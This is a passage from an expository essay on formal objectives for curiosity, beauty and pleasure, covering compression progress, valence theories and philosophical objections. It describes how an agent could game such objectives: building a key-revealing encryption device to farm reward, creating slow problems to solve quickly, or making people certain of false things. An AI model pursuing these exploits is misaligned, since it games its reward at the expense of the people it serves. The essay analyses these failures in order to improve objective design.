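The device has to withhold the key at first, because if the agent chose the key, it would already know how to compress the result. Instead, the agent receives what looks like static, which it cannot compress. When the key arrives, the agent can compress the whole stream into a short description. The device can then choose a new key and repeat the process.

The incentive is strong. Suppose the device encrypts a gigabyte of zeros, which is 8 billion bits, with a 256-bit key. Before the key arrives, the agent needs about 8 billion bits to store the encrypted data. Afterward it needs only a program for the cipher, the key and the number of zeros, perhaps 5,000 bits in total, so receiving the key saves almost all of the 8 billion bits.

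Now suppose the agent also has a gigabyte of astronomical observations, and that discovering the law of gravity halves this record. The agent gets a reward of 4 billion bits, but only once. The law will keep shortening the record of new observations, but the old and new versions of the compressor will both include it, so the difference between them will be zero. After a thousand rounds, the encryption device has yielded 8 trillion bits of reward, while the law of gravity has still yielded only 4 billion. Einstein's theory would add some more, but physics has a limited number of laws to discover, whereas there are about 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

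The agent would not run out of storage either. Once it has the program for the cipher, it needs to store only about 256 bits per round, so a million rounds would fit in 32 megabytes.

This is a degenerate optimum of the kind the red square illustrated. As Arbital describes the general pattern, the designer considers a limited set of options, sees that art and science score best among them, and concludes that a machine with this goal will do art and science, but the machine searches a larger set. Arbital suggests that people overlook options like the device because they naturally look for actions they would find worthwhile themselves. It also warns that after one bad option is banned, a similar one often becomes the highest-scoring. For example, an agent that lost points for encryption might shuffle the zeros and ones of a long regular pattern and then reveal the order.

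Penalizing the agent for new data would remove the gain. Its reward would then be the decrease in the total length of its compressed history from one moment to the next. It would lose 8 billion bits when the encrypted data arrived and regain slightly less when it saw the key. Over a lifetime, its total reward would be the initial length of the history minus the final length. The best policy would be to end with the shortest possible history, so the agent would sit in the dark to avoid new data.

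### Can the formula be repaired?

*Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (Looks, 2010) analyzes Steve Rayhawk's version of the same objection. A pseudorandom number generator turns a secret seed of n bits into a sequence of 2ⁿ bits that looks random. An agent that learns the seed can then compress the sequence to about n bits. The paper shows that the size of the reward depends on how the agent counts computing time.

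If the formula ignores computing time, the reward almost disappears. A short program could try every possible seed and check the results against the first few bits of the sequence. The sequence therefore already had a short description, and learning the seed hardly shortens that description.

Schmidhuber also considers a measure that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so that making a program twice as fast lowers the measure by one bit. Looks calculates that the reward for learning the seed then grows only with the logarithm of n. The gigabyte device would give a larger reward, because its key is longer relative to its output, but the reward would still be very small. Trying all 2²⁵⁶ keys, at about a thousand steps each, takes 2²⁶⁶ steps, which adds 266 bits to the measure. Producing the gigabyte with a known key takes about 2³³ steps, which adds 33 bits. The two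 programs are about equally long, because one has to store the key and the other has to store a similar amount of encrypted data to check its guesses. The reward for the reveal is therefore roughly 230 bits instead of 8 billion.

These calculations credit the agent with a program it could never run. No physical computer could try 2²⁵⁶ keys, so until the agent receives the key, its real compressor needs 8 billion bits. Looks points out that compression progress was intended for agents with such limits.

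Information gain reduces the reward in a different way. Suppose the observer knows how the device works and is uncertain only about the key. Before the reveal, each key has a probability of 1/2²⁵⁶. Afterward one key has a probability of 1, and the information gain is

1 × log₂(1 / 2⁻²⁵⁶) = 256 bits

Each round now yields 256 bits, however long the encrypted stream is. That is about 31 million times less than 8 billion bits, so learning the law of gravity might now yield a reward comparable to that of a single round. But the agent can have as many rounds as it likes, and it can make each one very short because longer streams no longer increase the reward. A device that revealed a million keys per second would yield 256 million bits per second. It would not even need to encrypt anything, because looking at 256 hidden coin tosses produces the same information gain if the observer's hypotheses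 include how the coins landed.

The exploit disappears if the list of hypotheses contains only general laws and leaves out particular keys and coin tosses, but then the designer, not the formula, has decided in advance which facts are worth knowing. Looks accepts this in proposing *weighted compression progress*, which gives no weight to pseudorandom sequences and more to things like human faces and the contents of books. Looks admits that this is less elegant. The score now depends on the weights, which compression theory cannot supply.

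Schmidhuber's original formula offers another defense, because the old and new compressors must work on the same history, which includes the key by the time they are compared. In the first round, the old compressor has no routine for using the key, so the agent earns the full 8 billion bits. By the second round, the old compressor may already have a routine for finding a key in the data and applying it. If so, it does as well as the new one, and the reward is zero. On this reading, the trick stops earning a reward once the agent has learned it, much as a person would get bored with it.

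This defense works only if a new key counts as data for the compressor to read. Looks's calculation treats the seed as part of the compression program, so learning it is an improvement. A neural network that had to store each key in its own connections would also improve every time. The device could also switch to a new cipher in each round and reveal the rules along with the key. A compressor that could follow any rules it found in its data would still get no reward, but it would also get none when a physics lecturer wrote the law of gravity on the board. The strict reading therefore blocks the device only by removing the reward for understanding a clear explanation.

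Yudkowsky's and Arbital's accounts of the exchange include no answer from Schmidhuber. Looks thanks him for discussing the objection but doesn't report what he said. Schmidhuber's 2008 paper does provide a partial defense, since it treats curiosity as one reward among others, which could be added to an external reward for, say, completing a useful task. But a task worth a hundred points would have little influence on an agent that earned 8 billion points every time it saw a key. The paper also explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat."

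Looks's second objection is that people are less patient than the theory assumes. An agent that maximizes its total progress should study a painting in whatever order teaches it most in the long run. Psychologists find that people value a reward r after a delay t at roughly r/(1 + t), a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. They then prefer a reward of 10 today to a reward of 15 tomorrow, which is worth only 7.5 today. Ten days earlier, they would prefer the larger reward, which is worth 1.25 at that point, compared with 0.91 for the smaller one. Looks suggests that people prefer works that control the pace for them, even if they learn less from these works overall. A detective novel controls the pace by withholding the murderer's name until the last chapter.

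### Interest as expected progress

All of these measures score progress after it has happened. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that this is little help to an agent deciding what to study next, because it would have to study something to learn its score. They redefine interest as the compression progress an observer can expect from further effort. This is close to ordinary usage, since people often call something interesting because they suspect there is more to discover about it.

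Their main tool is the *complexity-runtime profile*. For each number of steps r, it gives the length of the shortest program that can print the data within r steps. A string of 10,000 zeros has a short program that runs quickly, so its profile drops almost immediately. The profile of 10,000 coin flips stays near 10,000 bits however large r gets. The profile of the first 10,000 binary digits of π also starts near 10,000 bits, but it drops once r is large enough for a short program to calculate the digits. Each drop is a breakthrough, and they ask whether another can be predicted from the profile so far.

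Herrmann and Schmidhuber apply this to the new object together with everything the observer already knows. The new object may be random and add nothing useful, or it may have a pattern of its own. They are most interested in the case where the object reveals a better description of the observer's older memories, or where those memories make the object easier to describe.

They prove that the best predictor of another breakthrough is the *stagnation length*, which is how far the search has gone since the last one, measured in bits of model complexity. Each extra bit without a breakthrough roughly halves the chance of another, apart from a correction that depends on the length of the data. Ten more bits cut the chance by a factor of about a thousand. The size and number of earlier breakthroughs hardly matter in the theory, although many practical systems rely on the size of recent progress.

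The forecast also depends on a *prior*, an assumption about which kinds of data are common in the world. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three. Suppose that at most 100 more bits could be saved:

| Prior | How the world produces data | Chance of another breakthrough | Expected saving if there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Someone types symbols at random | Low after a long stagnation | About 2 bits |
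| Algorithmic | Someone types a program at random and runs it | About 99 times higher | About 50 bits |
| Speed | The same, but slow programs are rarer | Close to zero | About 50 bits |

The algorithmic prior predicts much more progress than the length prior. In this example, it gives a breakthrough about 99 times the probability and predicts 25 times the saving, so its predicted progress is nearly 2,500 times as large. An observer using the speed prior assumes that any better description would already have been found. In *Position*, an earlier version of the argument, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) stress how sensitive the forecasts are to the choice of prior.

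The theorems convert model complexity into computing time using the *Busy Beaver function*, which gives the largest number of steps that a program of a given length can run before halting. This function grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, so most of the running times in the theory are physically impossible.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore tested the pattern on three simple systems that can in principle carry out any computation. They ran every program up to a certain length for as many as 100,000 steps and recorded how the shortest program for each output changed as they allowed more time.

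- **2-Tag systems** repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. The test covered about 120 million programs.
- **Rule 110** updates a row of black and white cells according to the colors of their neighbors. The test covered about 34 million starting patterns on a row of 512 cells.
- **Brainfuck** is a deliberately tiny programming language. The test used seven of its eight instructions and covered about 2.3 billion programs.

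In all three systems, the longer it had been since the last improvement, the less improvement remained on average. The algorithmic prior again gave the most optimistic forecasts. The speed prior's forecasts were less pessimistic than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where programs need some time to produce anything complicated. These results support the theorem for short computer programs, but they don't show that it holds for songs or scientific theories. Herrmann and Schmidhuber expect richer subjects to behave differently. They suggest that in biology or the weather, each discovery raises new puzzles, so a long record of progress may predict more than the latest breakthrough does.

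The new definition does not solve the encryption problem. A complexity-runtime profile measures how long a program takes to run but leaves out the time needed to find it. A program containing the right key prints the encrypted gigabyte quickly, so the profile drops early even while the key is secret, and revealing the key barely changes it. That would remove the reward, but for the same unrealistic reason as free computing time did in Looks's analysis. Herrmann and Schmidhuber assume that a well-designed learner will stay close to the ideal profile, which encryption is designed to prevent.

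Their practical advice makes the device more attractive to a real learner. They recommend studying whatever has produced progress most recently, and a device that reveals a key every minute has always produced progress within the last minute. The key is also a good example of a new object that helps the observer describe its older memories better. An agent that expected another 8 billion bits from the next round would be right, so better forecasting would only strengthen its preference for the device. Their comparison of measures discusses the agent that gets stuck on static but not the one that builds an encryption device.

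Herrmann and Schmidhuber also point out that what teaches a person something may teach a machine nothing, and vice versa, because they know different things and learn in different ways. A program that maximizes its own compression progress selects things it can learn from. To interest a human audience, it would have to estimate the audience's progress, which takes place inside their heads.

### Counting only the structure

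Herrmann and Schmidhuber mention the work of Finzi and colleagues in one sentence, as a detailed account of description length for observers with limited computing power. That account suggests a better answer to the encryption problem, although it is meant to help researchers choose training data for AI models, not to define beauty or interest.

Finzi and colleagues consider an observer who can use only programs that finish within a time limit T. Each program assigns probabilities to the data the observer might see. The best program P is the one that minimizes

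length of P + average of log₂(1 / P(data))

The first term is the size of the model, and the second is the number of bits still needed to specify the data once the observer has the model. For the best model, Finzi and colleagues call the first term the *epiplexity* of the data and the second its *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure the observer can learn, while time-bounded entropy measures everything that looks random to that observer.

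A page of zeros has little time-bounded entropy and little epiplexity. Static has a great deal of time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, because the best model of it just assigns every picture the same probability. An observer without the key can't tell the encrypted gigabyte from static, so for that observer it also has about 8 billion bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity.

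When the device reveals the key, the total description shrinks by nearly 8 billion bits, almost all of them from the time-bounded entropy. The model grows by a few thousand bits because it now has to include the cipher. In the next round the observer already has the cipher, and the new key is another 256 random bits. A reward for growth in epiplexity would therefore give a few thousand bits once and then stop. If the observer stored each key as part of its model, the reward would keep giving 256 bits per round, as information gain does.

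An optimizer with this objective would mostly stop favoring encryption and instead select data that requires the largest possible model. Great novels and the human body might qualify, but so might the tax codes of a thousand imaginary countries, each with different rules.

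## Formal definitions of pleasure and pain

Schmidhuber's theory leaves out the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day, because the bather learns nothing from it. An objective built on enjoyment has to include that pleasure, so it needs a formula for *valence*, which is how good or bad an experience feels.

Some formulas add up how a person feels from moment to moment. Others measure how fast things are improving. A more speculative theory measures pleasure by the symmetry of a mathematical description of the experience, though nobody can yet calculate that symmetry. These approaches can give different results even in simple cases. If someone feels equally content all day, the sum grows every hour while the rate of improvement stays at zero.

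### Adding up moments

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, writing in 1789, used "utility" to mean pleasure and the absence of pain. Modern economists use the word for the weight an outcome has in a person's decisions, which they infer from choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call Bentham's version *experienced utility* and the modern one *decision utility*. They illustrate the difference with a man who has severe amnesia and two toasters, one of which gives him an electric shock. Each morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters. They therefore have the same decision utility for him, even though the one that shocks him has lower experienced utility.

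The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a way to measure experience in 1881. He imagined a machine that continuously draws a graph of how much pleasure a person feels. The person's happiness between two times is the area between the curve and the zero line, or in symbols

total = ∫ u(t) dt

where u(t) is how good the moment t feels, with negative numbers for pain.

A simplified version of an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe shows how this works. In the short trial, a volunteer holds one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. The long trial adds 30 seconds at the end, during which the water warms by one degree. Suppose the pain is 8 throughout the first minute and then falls steadily to 4.

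| | Short trial | Long trial |
|---|---|---|
| First 60 seconds | 60 × 8 = 480 | 60 × 8 = 480 |
| Next 30 seconds | 0 | 30 × 6 = 180 |
| Total pain | 480 | 660 |
| Average of worst and final moments | 8 | 6 |

The long trial contains all the pain of the short one and more, yet 22 of 32 volunteers chose to repeat the long one. Among the 21 whose pain had clearly fallen as the water warmed, 17 chose the long one.

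The last row of the table shows why. People remember such an episode as roughly as bad as the average of its worst moment and its end, and almost ignore how long it lasted. The same pattern appeared among patients at a Toronto hospital who had a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. The examinations took 23 minutes on average and varied widely in length, but length had a correlation of only 0.03 with how bad patients later said the examination was.

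A program that maximized ratings collected afterward would therefore add a milder ending to every painful procedure, even though this prolongs the discomfort. Doctors tested such an ending in a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, hoping to make patients more willing to come back for later examinations. For half of them, the doctors left the tube in place for about a minute after finishing, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. Those patients gave the procedure better ratings.

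### When moments can be added

Kahneman and colleagues prove exactly when a sum like Edgeworth's is justified. They start with three conditions:

1. Adding a neutral period, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, leaves the total unchanged.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

These conditions hold if and only if the total ranks experiences in the same order as

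∫ v(u(t)) dt

for some function v that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral moment. The function v converts a person's ratings into amounts that can be added. A fourth condition makes the conversion unnecessary. It requires that if two experiences both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time, their order stays the same. The total is then Edgeworth's plain area.

The sum needs a true zero, because otherwise the length of an experience distorts the result. Suppose someone rates a two-hour concert 3 throughout and a one-hour dinner 5. The concert totals 2 × 3 = 6 and the dinner 1 × 5 = 5, so the concert scores higher. But if a neutral moment on this person's scale is a 2, subtracting 2 from each rating gives the concert 2 × 1 = 2 and the dinner 1 × 3 = 3. Kahneman and colleagues think people can identify the neutral point reliably, much as they can tell when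 water feels neither hot nor cold.

It also needs a *ratio scale*, on which 8 means twice as much as 4. One minute of pain at 8 then adds up to less than three minutes at 4, by 8 to 12. But if the pain rated 8 is really four times as bad as the pain rated 4, the single minute is worse, by 16 to 12. By the theorem, some correct conversion exists, but finding it requires asking people to compare experiences of different lengths. Memories are a poor guide. People do better when they see descriptions of two experiences side by side, and they then almost always reject the one that just adds more pain.

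To choose for a group, a machine also has to compare different people's feelings. Suppose Ana rates one song 6 and another 4, while Ben rates them 3 and 4. The first song has the higher total, 9 to 8. But if one of Ben's points stands for three times as much pleasure as one of Ana's, the second song has the higher total, 16 to 15. Tripling Ben's ratings doesn't change his preferences, so the theorem can't determine how much pleasure his points represent compared with Ana's.

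Some evidence suggests that people use similar scales. For 53 of the colonoscopy patients, an observer estimated the pain every minute. The average of the observer's highest and final estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later ratings. This suggests that observers can tell who is suffering more, but it doesn't show that an 8 feels the same to everyone. A patient who felt everything twice as strongly might give the same ratings and make the same faces.

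### What the sum leaves out

The third condition is the most controversial, because it lets a machine score each part of a life separately. But whether someone enjoys a long walk in the afternoon depends on whether they spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the formula adds up feelings, not activities. If the tennis player is too tired to enjoy the walk, the graph already includes the lower enjoyment.

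That reply doesn't help with the order of events. By this formula, a life that begins in misery and ends in joy is exactly as good as the same life in reverse, and many people would disagree. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, raises philosophical problems with both separability and this neutrality about time. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) makes the more practical objection that episodes that can be added together may be hard to find, because the measurement must capture everything relevant about how each one feels and each must be fully independent of the rest. A safari, for example, can keep giving pleasure for years through the stories people tell about it.

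The formula has no term for variety, so the life with the highest total is the single most pleasant feeling, held for as long as possible. Food stops being pleasant once a person has had enough, so a machine that maximized an ordinary person's pleasure would have to vary that person's experiences. A machine that could alter the brain would not need to, and some philosophers imagine a universe in which all matter is arranged to feel pleasure. Maximizing the sum would also mean replacing one hour of ecstasy scored at 1,000 with 1,001 hours of mild contentment scored at 1 each.

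Kahneman and colleagues don't recommend any of this. They say their theory applies only where someone has already decided that pleasure and pain are what matter, as in the choice between two medical procedures. The philosopher Robert Nozick used the thought experiment of an experience machine to question whether pleasure and pain are all that matters in a life.

### Valence as a rate of improvement

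Many pleasures seem to come from change. A warm room is delightful to someone who has just come in from the snow, but an hour later they hardly notice it. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) turns this idea into a definition.

The free-energy principle, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, assumes that a brain has a model of what causes its sensations and tries to keep those sensations unsurprising. Surprise has its usual meaning from information theory, with the probabilities coming from the brain's model. It is hard to calculate directly, so the theory uses a quantity called *free energy*:

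F = surprise + the gap between the brain's beliefs and the best beliefs its model allows

The gap is never negative, so free energy is always at least as large as surprise. In simple cases, minimizing it amounts to minimizing the error in the brain's predictions. Joffily and Coricelli define valence as the rate at which free energy falls:

valence = −dF/dt

This resembles compression progress, since both reward improvement rather than a good final state. But compression progress rewards only learning, whereas a person can also reduce free energy by changing their surroundings, for instance by going home from a confusing party. The model's expectations come partly from evolution, so states that endanger an animal can count as surprising even if the animal has been in them before.

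Joffily and Coricelli also define several emotions by whether the change is speeding up or slowing down.

| Free energy | Emotion |
|---|---|
| Falling faster and faster | Hope |
| Falling more and more slowly | Happiness |
| Rising faster and faster | Fear |
| Rising more and more slowly | Unhappiness |
| Stops rising and starts to fall | Relief |
| Stops falling and starts to rise | Disappointment |
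| Constant | Neutral |

Their everyday examples are jokes and magic tricks, which first surprise people and then please them most when they understand. They note that seeing someone break the laws of physics outside a theater would probably be disturbing.

The evidence is a computer simulation in which two programs estimated how often a slot machine paid out over 320 plays. In the middle of the run, the probability switched between 90 and 10 percent every 20 plays. One program explicitly estimated how changeable the machine was. The other used valence instead, reducing the certainty of its beliefs when free energy rose and increasing it when free energy fell. This second program followed the changes about as well with a simpler model. It did best with a slightly negative "mood," a constant setting that made it give more weight to recent results. The simulation shows that such a signal would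 be useful for learning, but not that the signal feels like anything or that pleasure and pain in people work this way.

### Why a good life would feel neutral

Suppose someone has a bad week that improves on Wednesday and Thursday.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free energy | 10 | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Valence since the previous day | – | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

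By Saturday everything is fine, but on this theory the person feels exactly as neutral as on Tuesday, when everything was going wrong. Joffily and Coricelli accept this, noting that a neutral state can have either high or low surprise. That fits the warm room but not a toothache that stays equally bad all afternoon. A defender could say that the ache keeps causing new errors somewhere in the brain's model, since the theory gives each level of the model its own valence. That might be true, but it makes the theory harder to test.

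The cold-water experiment is also a problem for the theory. As the water warmed over 30 seconds, the pain of most volunteers fell from about 8.5 to 4.4 on a 14-point scale. If their free energy fell too, the warming should have felt good, but none of the volunteers described it as pleasant.

More recent versions add expectations about the future. *How mood tunes prediction* (2020) suggests that a person's overall sense of how things are going depends on how they expect free energy to change. *Beauty and Uncertainty as Transformative Factors* (2022) describes accounts in which valence reflects confidence in one's own model of the world. Under these accounts, a secure, settled life could feel good for years, but a machine could also raise valence by making people certain of false things, as long as they never found out. Psychologists have tested related ideas by tracking people's happiness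 during games of chance.

### Creating problems in order to solve them

If improvement feels good, a machine might seem to have a reason to cause trouble so that it can end it. Whether it does depends on how the objective counts bad moments. With the plain definition, everything in the middle cancels, and the total over a lifetime is

free energy at the start − free energy at the end

Setting fire to a house and putting the fire out gains nothing, because the fear costs as much as the relief is worth.

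Other ways of counting give different results. Suppose a problem raises free energy by 1 each day for eight days, and the machine then solves it in one day.

| How the objective counts each day | Eight days of trouble | One day of relief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | −8 | +8 | 0 |
| Good days only | 0 | +8 | +8 |
| Squared, keeping the sign | −8 | +64 | +56 |
| Bad days count double | −16 | +8 | −8 |

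In the second and third rows, the machine maximizes its formula by creating as many slow problems with sudden solutions as it can. Kahneman and colleagues' first theorem allows all four rows, because each is a possible choice of the function v. The second row is probably the most realistic danger, because a program that counts smiles or thank-you messages records the relief but not the worry.

Counting bad days double removes the incentive, but the objective still isn't a good one. Once free energy is as low as it can go, the person has nothing left to gain, however long they live. The machine could then increase its score only by starting again with someone else, perhaps by creating a new person who begins life very confused.

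### Pleasure as symmetry

A much bolder theory, the *symmetry theory of valence*, holds that how pleasant an experience is corresponds to the symmetry of a mathematical object that represents it. Johnson (2016), who proposed this in *Principia Qualia*, assumes that such an object can describe any conscious experience completely, that the object has a rich structure, and that some experiences really do feel better than others. *QRI's Symmetry Theory of Valence*, a page from the Qualia Research Institute, which Johnson co-founded, describes this as a law of nature for every conscious system, not just human brains.

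In mathematics, an object is symmetrical if some change, such as a rotation or reflection, leaves it looking the same. A square has eight such changes, counting the one that does nothing, while a rectangle that is not a square has only four. Birkhoff gave points for symmetry in a polygon. Johnson looks for symmetry in a person's experience rather than in the object they are looking at, so the theory could explain why seeing a lopsided face or taking a hot bath feels good, if the experience is symmetrical.

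The theory is much less complete than Birkhoff's formula, however. QRI sets it out in two steps:

1. A function C turns recordings of a brain into a mathematical object S.
2. An interpreter I reads the properties of the experience, including its valence, from S.

In this theory, valence corresponds to the symmetry of S. But nobody knows what kind of object S is, how to calculate C, or which of the many possible measures of symmetry to use.

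The choice of object matters. A list of four brightness levels, 5, 5, 5, 5, stays the same if any two entries are swapped. Adding 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the entries gives 5, 6, 7, 8. The new list contains the same information, since subtracting those numbers recovers the original, but swapping any two entries changes it. QRI acknowledges that the theory would be ill-defined if the choice of object were arbitrary. It suggests preferring objects that require the least transformation of the brain data, and hopes that a physical description of the right part of the brain will eventually be enough.

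Johnson bases his choice of symmetry on hints, many of them from music. Two-month-old infants respond differently to harmonious and dissonant sounds, and hearing two favorite songs at once is worse than hearing one. These examples concern the symmetry of sounds, which might trigger pleasure even if pleasure itself isn't symmetry. *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021) gives another kind of reason. Its author, QRI's Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, began as a skeptic and came to accept the theory over about three years, partly through meditation and other intense experiences. Such experiences may be a good way to find a hypothesis, but other people can't check them.

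### What perfect symmetry would feel like

In *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview*, Gómez-Emilsson (2020) expects the most pleasant states to contain almost no information. Maximizing symmetry would therefore produce something like an intense, uniform bliss with no thoughts, people or events in it. In ordinary life, boredom prevents this. Gómez-Emilsson describes boredom as a mechanism that breaks up symmetry. For example, a visitor enjoys a cathedral for a while, and then the brain adds some dissonance so that the visitor moves on. An optimizer would remove this mechanism because it reduces symmetry.

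According to the same talk, white noise should feel neutral, and some of the worst experiences should be highly regular patterns with a few flaws. If so, valence can't simply rise with symmetry, because those experiences are more symmetrical than noise but feel far worse. The formula needs a separate term for dissonance. The exact form of that term would be critical for an optimizer, because the best states would lie close to some of the worst.

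### Byrnes's objections

Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety and the brain, challenged the theory in online discussions with its supporters. He asked what change could leave a brain or an experience the same, as symmetry requires. Reflecting the brain front to back would swap two quite different halves. If symmetry instead means that the experience is easy to compress, then a stubbed toe that drives out every other thought should be pleasant, because there is little else to describe.

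Johnson replied that the theory is about the mathematical object, not the layout of the brain, and that the right measure should be obvious once a complete theory of consciousness exists. Johnson called the theory a "dependent formalism." This answers the point about the mirror, but it also means nobody can calculate the valence of anything until someone solves the much larger problem of explaining consciousness.

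Byrnes also thinks the theory looks for pleasure at the wrong level. Whether Mario is winning a video game depends on what the game's data mean, so one would not expect it to appear as a large-scale pattern in the console's memory chips. Likewise, pleasure and pain should depend on particular signals and how they affect decisions. Byrnes cannot see how a signal from an injury would reliably disturb a pattern across the whole brain, or how a single neuron would detect that pattern and respond.

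Supporters answered that the brain, unlike a games console, may compute with waves, in which case its overall pattern could show how well it is doing. One compared valence to viscosity, which is a property of a whole liquid rather than of any one atom, and suggested that the whole brain might influence single neurons through electromagnetic fields. The comparison shows that a property of the whole can be physically real. But physicists can measure viscosity and explain how it arises from molecules, and the symmetry theory has no equivalent explanation yet.

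### Tests of the symmetry theory

Researchers could test some of the theory's predictions with rough substitutes for the missing object. Johnson proposed stimulating the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, with magnetic pulses at frequencies that fit together, such as 1, 2, 4 and 6 cycles per second. This should feel better than frequencies that are slightly off, such as 1.01, 2.01, 3.98 and 6.02. Each session would have to last a while, because even the fastest-drifting frequency on Johnson's full list would take about 14 seconds to slip by one cycle.

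A more revealing test concerns the brain's pleasure centers, small regions that seem to contribute especially strongly to enjoyment. In this theory they are only "tuning knobs" that help the whole brain fall into harmony. Gómez-Emilsson draws two predictions from this:

- Activating the pleasure centers while something blocks the brain-wide harmony should not feel good.
- Creating the harmony while something blocks the pleasure centers should feel good anyway.

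Scientists call such a result a *double dissociation*. It would be strong evidence against the theory if pleasure followed the pleasure centers in both cases, but hard for rival theories to explain if pleasure followed the harmony. A supporter could still blame a failure on the measure of harmony, which is only a proxy for the symmetry of the unknown object.

In 2021, critics asked for a simpler test, in which researchers would record people's brain activity, ask how they felt, and check whether dissonance correlated with suffering. Johnson said that early results looked promising but that QRI had published nothing peer-reviewed. He hoped to have a paper under review within six months. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested the double dissociation.

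The closest data come from *jhana*, a series of deeply absorbed meditative states that people often describe as blissful. *Integrated Phenomenology and Brain Connectivity Demonstrate Changes in Nonlinear Processing in Jhana* (2025) compares brain recordings with self-reports over 29 sessions from one meditator with more than 20,000 hours of practice. It examines how brain regions interact but does not test whether symmetry causes pleasure. In the draft *Symmetry Landscapes of Valenced Experience*, Serna (2026) proposes applying similar measures to the internal activity of AI models, but the method's basic assumption remains untested in people.

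*Electroencephalogram recordings in Jhana states* (Fabus, Zerfas and colleagues, 2026) provides an open dataset that could make it easier to test whether symmetry in brain activity predicts pleasure. Researchers could choose one measure of symmetry before looking at the recordings, then compare it with the meditators' ratings of how pleasant each state was, if suitable ratings are available. They would also need recordings of equally focused but unpleasant states, such as severe pain, because otherwise the measure might only be detecting concentration.

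## Arguments that no formula could capture beauty or pleasure

Birkhoff left meaning out of his formula on purpose, and someone could try to add it. Several philosophers have argued that no formula could succeed, however much it included. Most of them had in mind a short rule that a critic might write down. A learned scorer, a neural network trained on human ratings to predict what people will like, is also a formula, but a very long one that can use a work's date, maker and audience as inputs. The philosophers' arguments against short rules may not apply to it.

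### Kant's denial of a principle of taste

Kant denied that there could be a principle of taste, by which he meant a general rule that would let someone infer from a description of an object that it is beautiful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment*, he held that a judgment of taste must rest on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure and must claim to hold for everyone. The first requirement is enough to make the argument. Nobody can judge a poem beautiful without taking pleasure in it. A proof can change what readers believe but can't make them feel pleasure, so it can't lead them to judge the poem beautiful.

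A defender of formulas can accept all of this. Kant's premises limit what counts as a person's own judgment, but an optimizer needs only an accurate number. A program could predict which poems will please careful readers without enjoying any of them, whether it is a one-line formula or a large network.

Kant's second requirement is harder to meet, because someone who calls a poem beautiful is claiming that everyone should enjoy it. Ratings only record who did enjoy it, so even a function that predicts them perfectly can't show who is right when readers disagree.

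### Sibley on "graceful" and "garish"

Sibley (1959), in *Aesthetic Concepts*, considered more specific words than "beautiful." Anyone with normal eyesight can see that a vase is pale pink and slightly curved. Seeing that it is delicate, graceful or garish also takes taste. Sibley agreed that a vase is delicate because of its colors and lines, but denied that any list of such features is ever enough:

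1. If some set of non-aesthetic features were sufficient for being graceful, anyone who knew that a thing had them would have to admit that it was graceful.
2. However full the description, someone who hasn't seen the thing can still wonder whether it is graceful.
3. Therefore no set of non-aesthetic features is sufficient.

Many ordinary words have no strict definition either, so Sibley also compared aesthetic words with words that have looser conditions. Being good at chess only ever counts toward a person's intelligence, and nobody could deny that someone with enough abilities of this kind is intelligent. An offer and an acceptance make a contract unless something like fraud or duress cancels it. Aesthetic words such as "graceful" don't follow even these looser rules. Pale colors, slimness and gentle curves are typical of delicate things, but also of insipid ones. A regular meter gives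 one poem its strength and makes another monotonous.

Sibley allowed some negative rules, such as that a picture of only a few pale blue and gray bars on a fawn background can't be fiery or gaudy. There are also a few marginal cases where a description does guarantee a quality, such as a description of a face so repulsive that it must be ugly. If Sibley is right, a short formula can sometimes show that a picture lacks the quality the designer wants, but it can almost never guarantee that the picture has it.

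Sibley rules out a checklist that would compel agreement, but a large learned function can give correct answers without being such a checklist. He thought the problem went beyond complexity, and that even a vast collection of sample shades and curves would not supply the missing conditions. But the second premise is about what a person can wonder, and someone can know every digit of a long number and still wonder whether it is prime, although the digits settle the matter. Sibley also wrote that a work's grace depends on its exact combination of colors and shapes, so that a slight change might make all the difference. A neural network can take that exact combination as its input.

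Sibley's example of a man with no taste provides a more practical warning. The man studies what other people call delicate and works out rules for guessing. He is often right, but a slight change in an object may ruin his calculations without his noticing. A scoring model trained on people's judgments is in a similar position, and an optimizer makes the weakness worse because it tries an enormous number of slight changes and keeps whichever ones raise the score.

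Nguyen offers a different reply in *Art as a Shelter from Science*. People do refuse to infer from a rule that a drawing is graceful, but Nguyen attributes this to a norm of a social practice, like a rule in a game. On this view, people refuse because of how they have chosen to appreciate art, not because of any mysterious feature of grace.

A related argument applies even to very long formulas. *Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* concludes that the aesthetic qualities of different works are incommensurable, even when the works are very similar in kind. Suppose a critic thinks that neither of two sonatas is better than the other, and still thinks so after someone slightly improves the first. No formula that gives each sonata a single score can reproduce these opinions, because the original scores would have to be equal, and the improved sonata would then have to score higher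 than the other.

A function could return a separate number for each quality, such as grace, power and wit. But an optimizer would need weights to combine them, and the critic's opinions don't provide any. The best reply for a defender of a formula is that the critic is uncertain which sonata is better, and an exact ranking could still exist without the critic knowing it.

### Walton's guernicas

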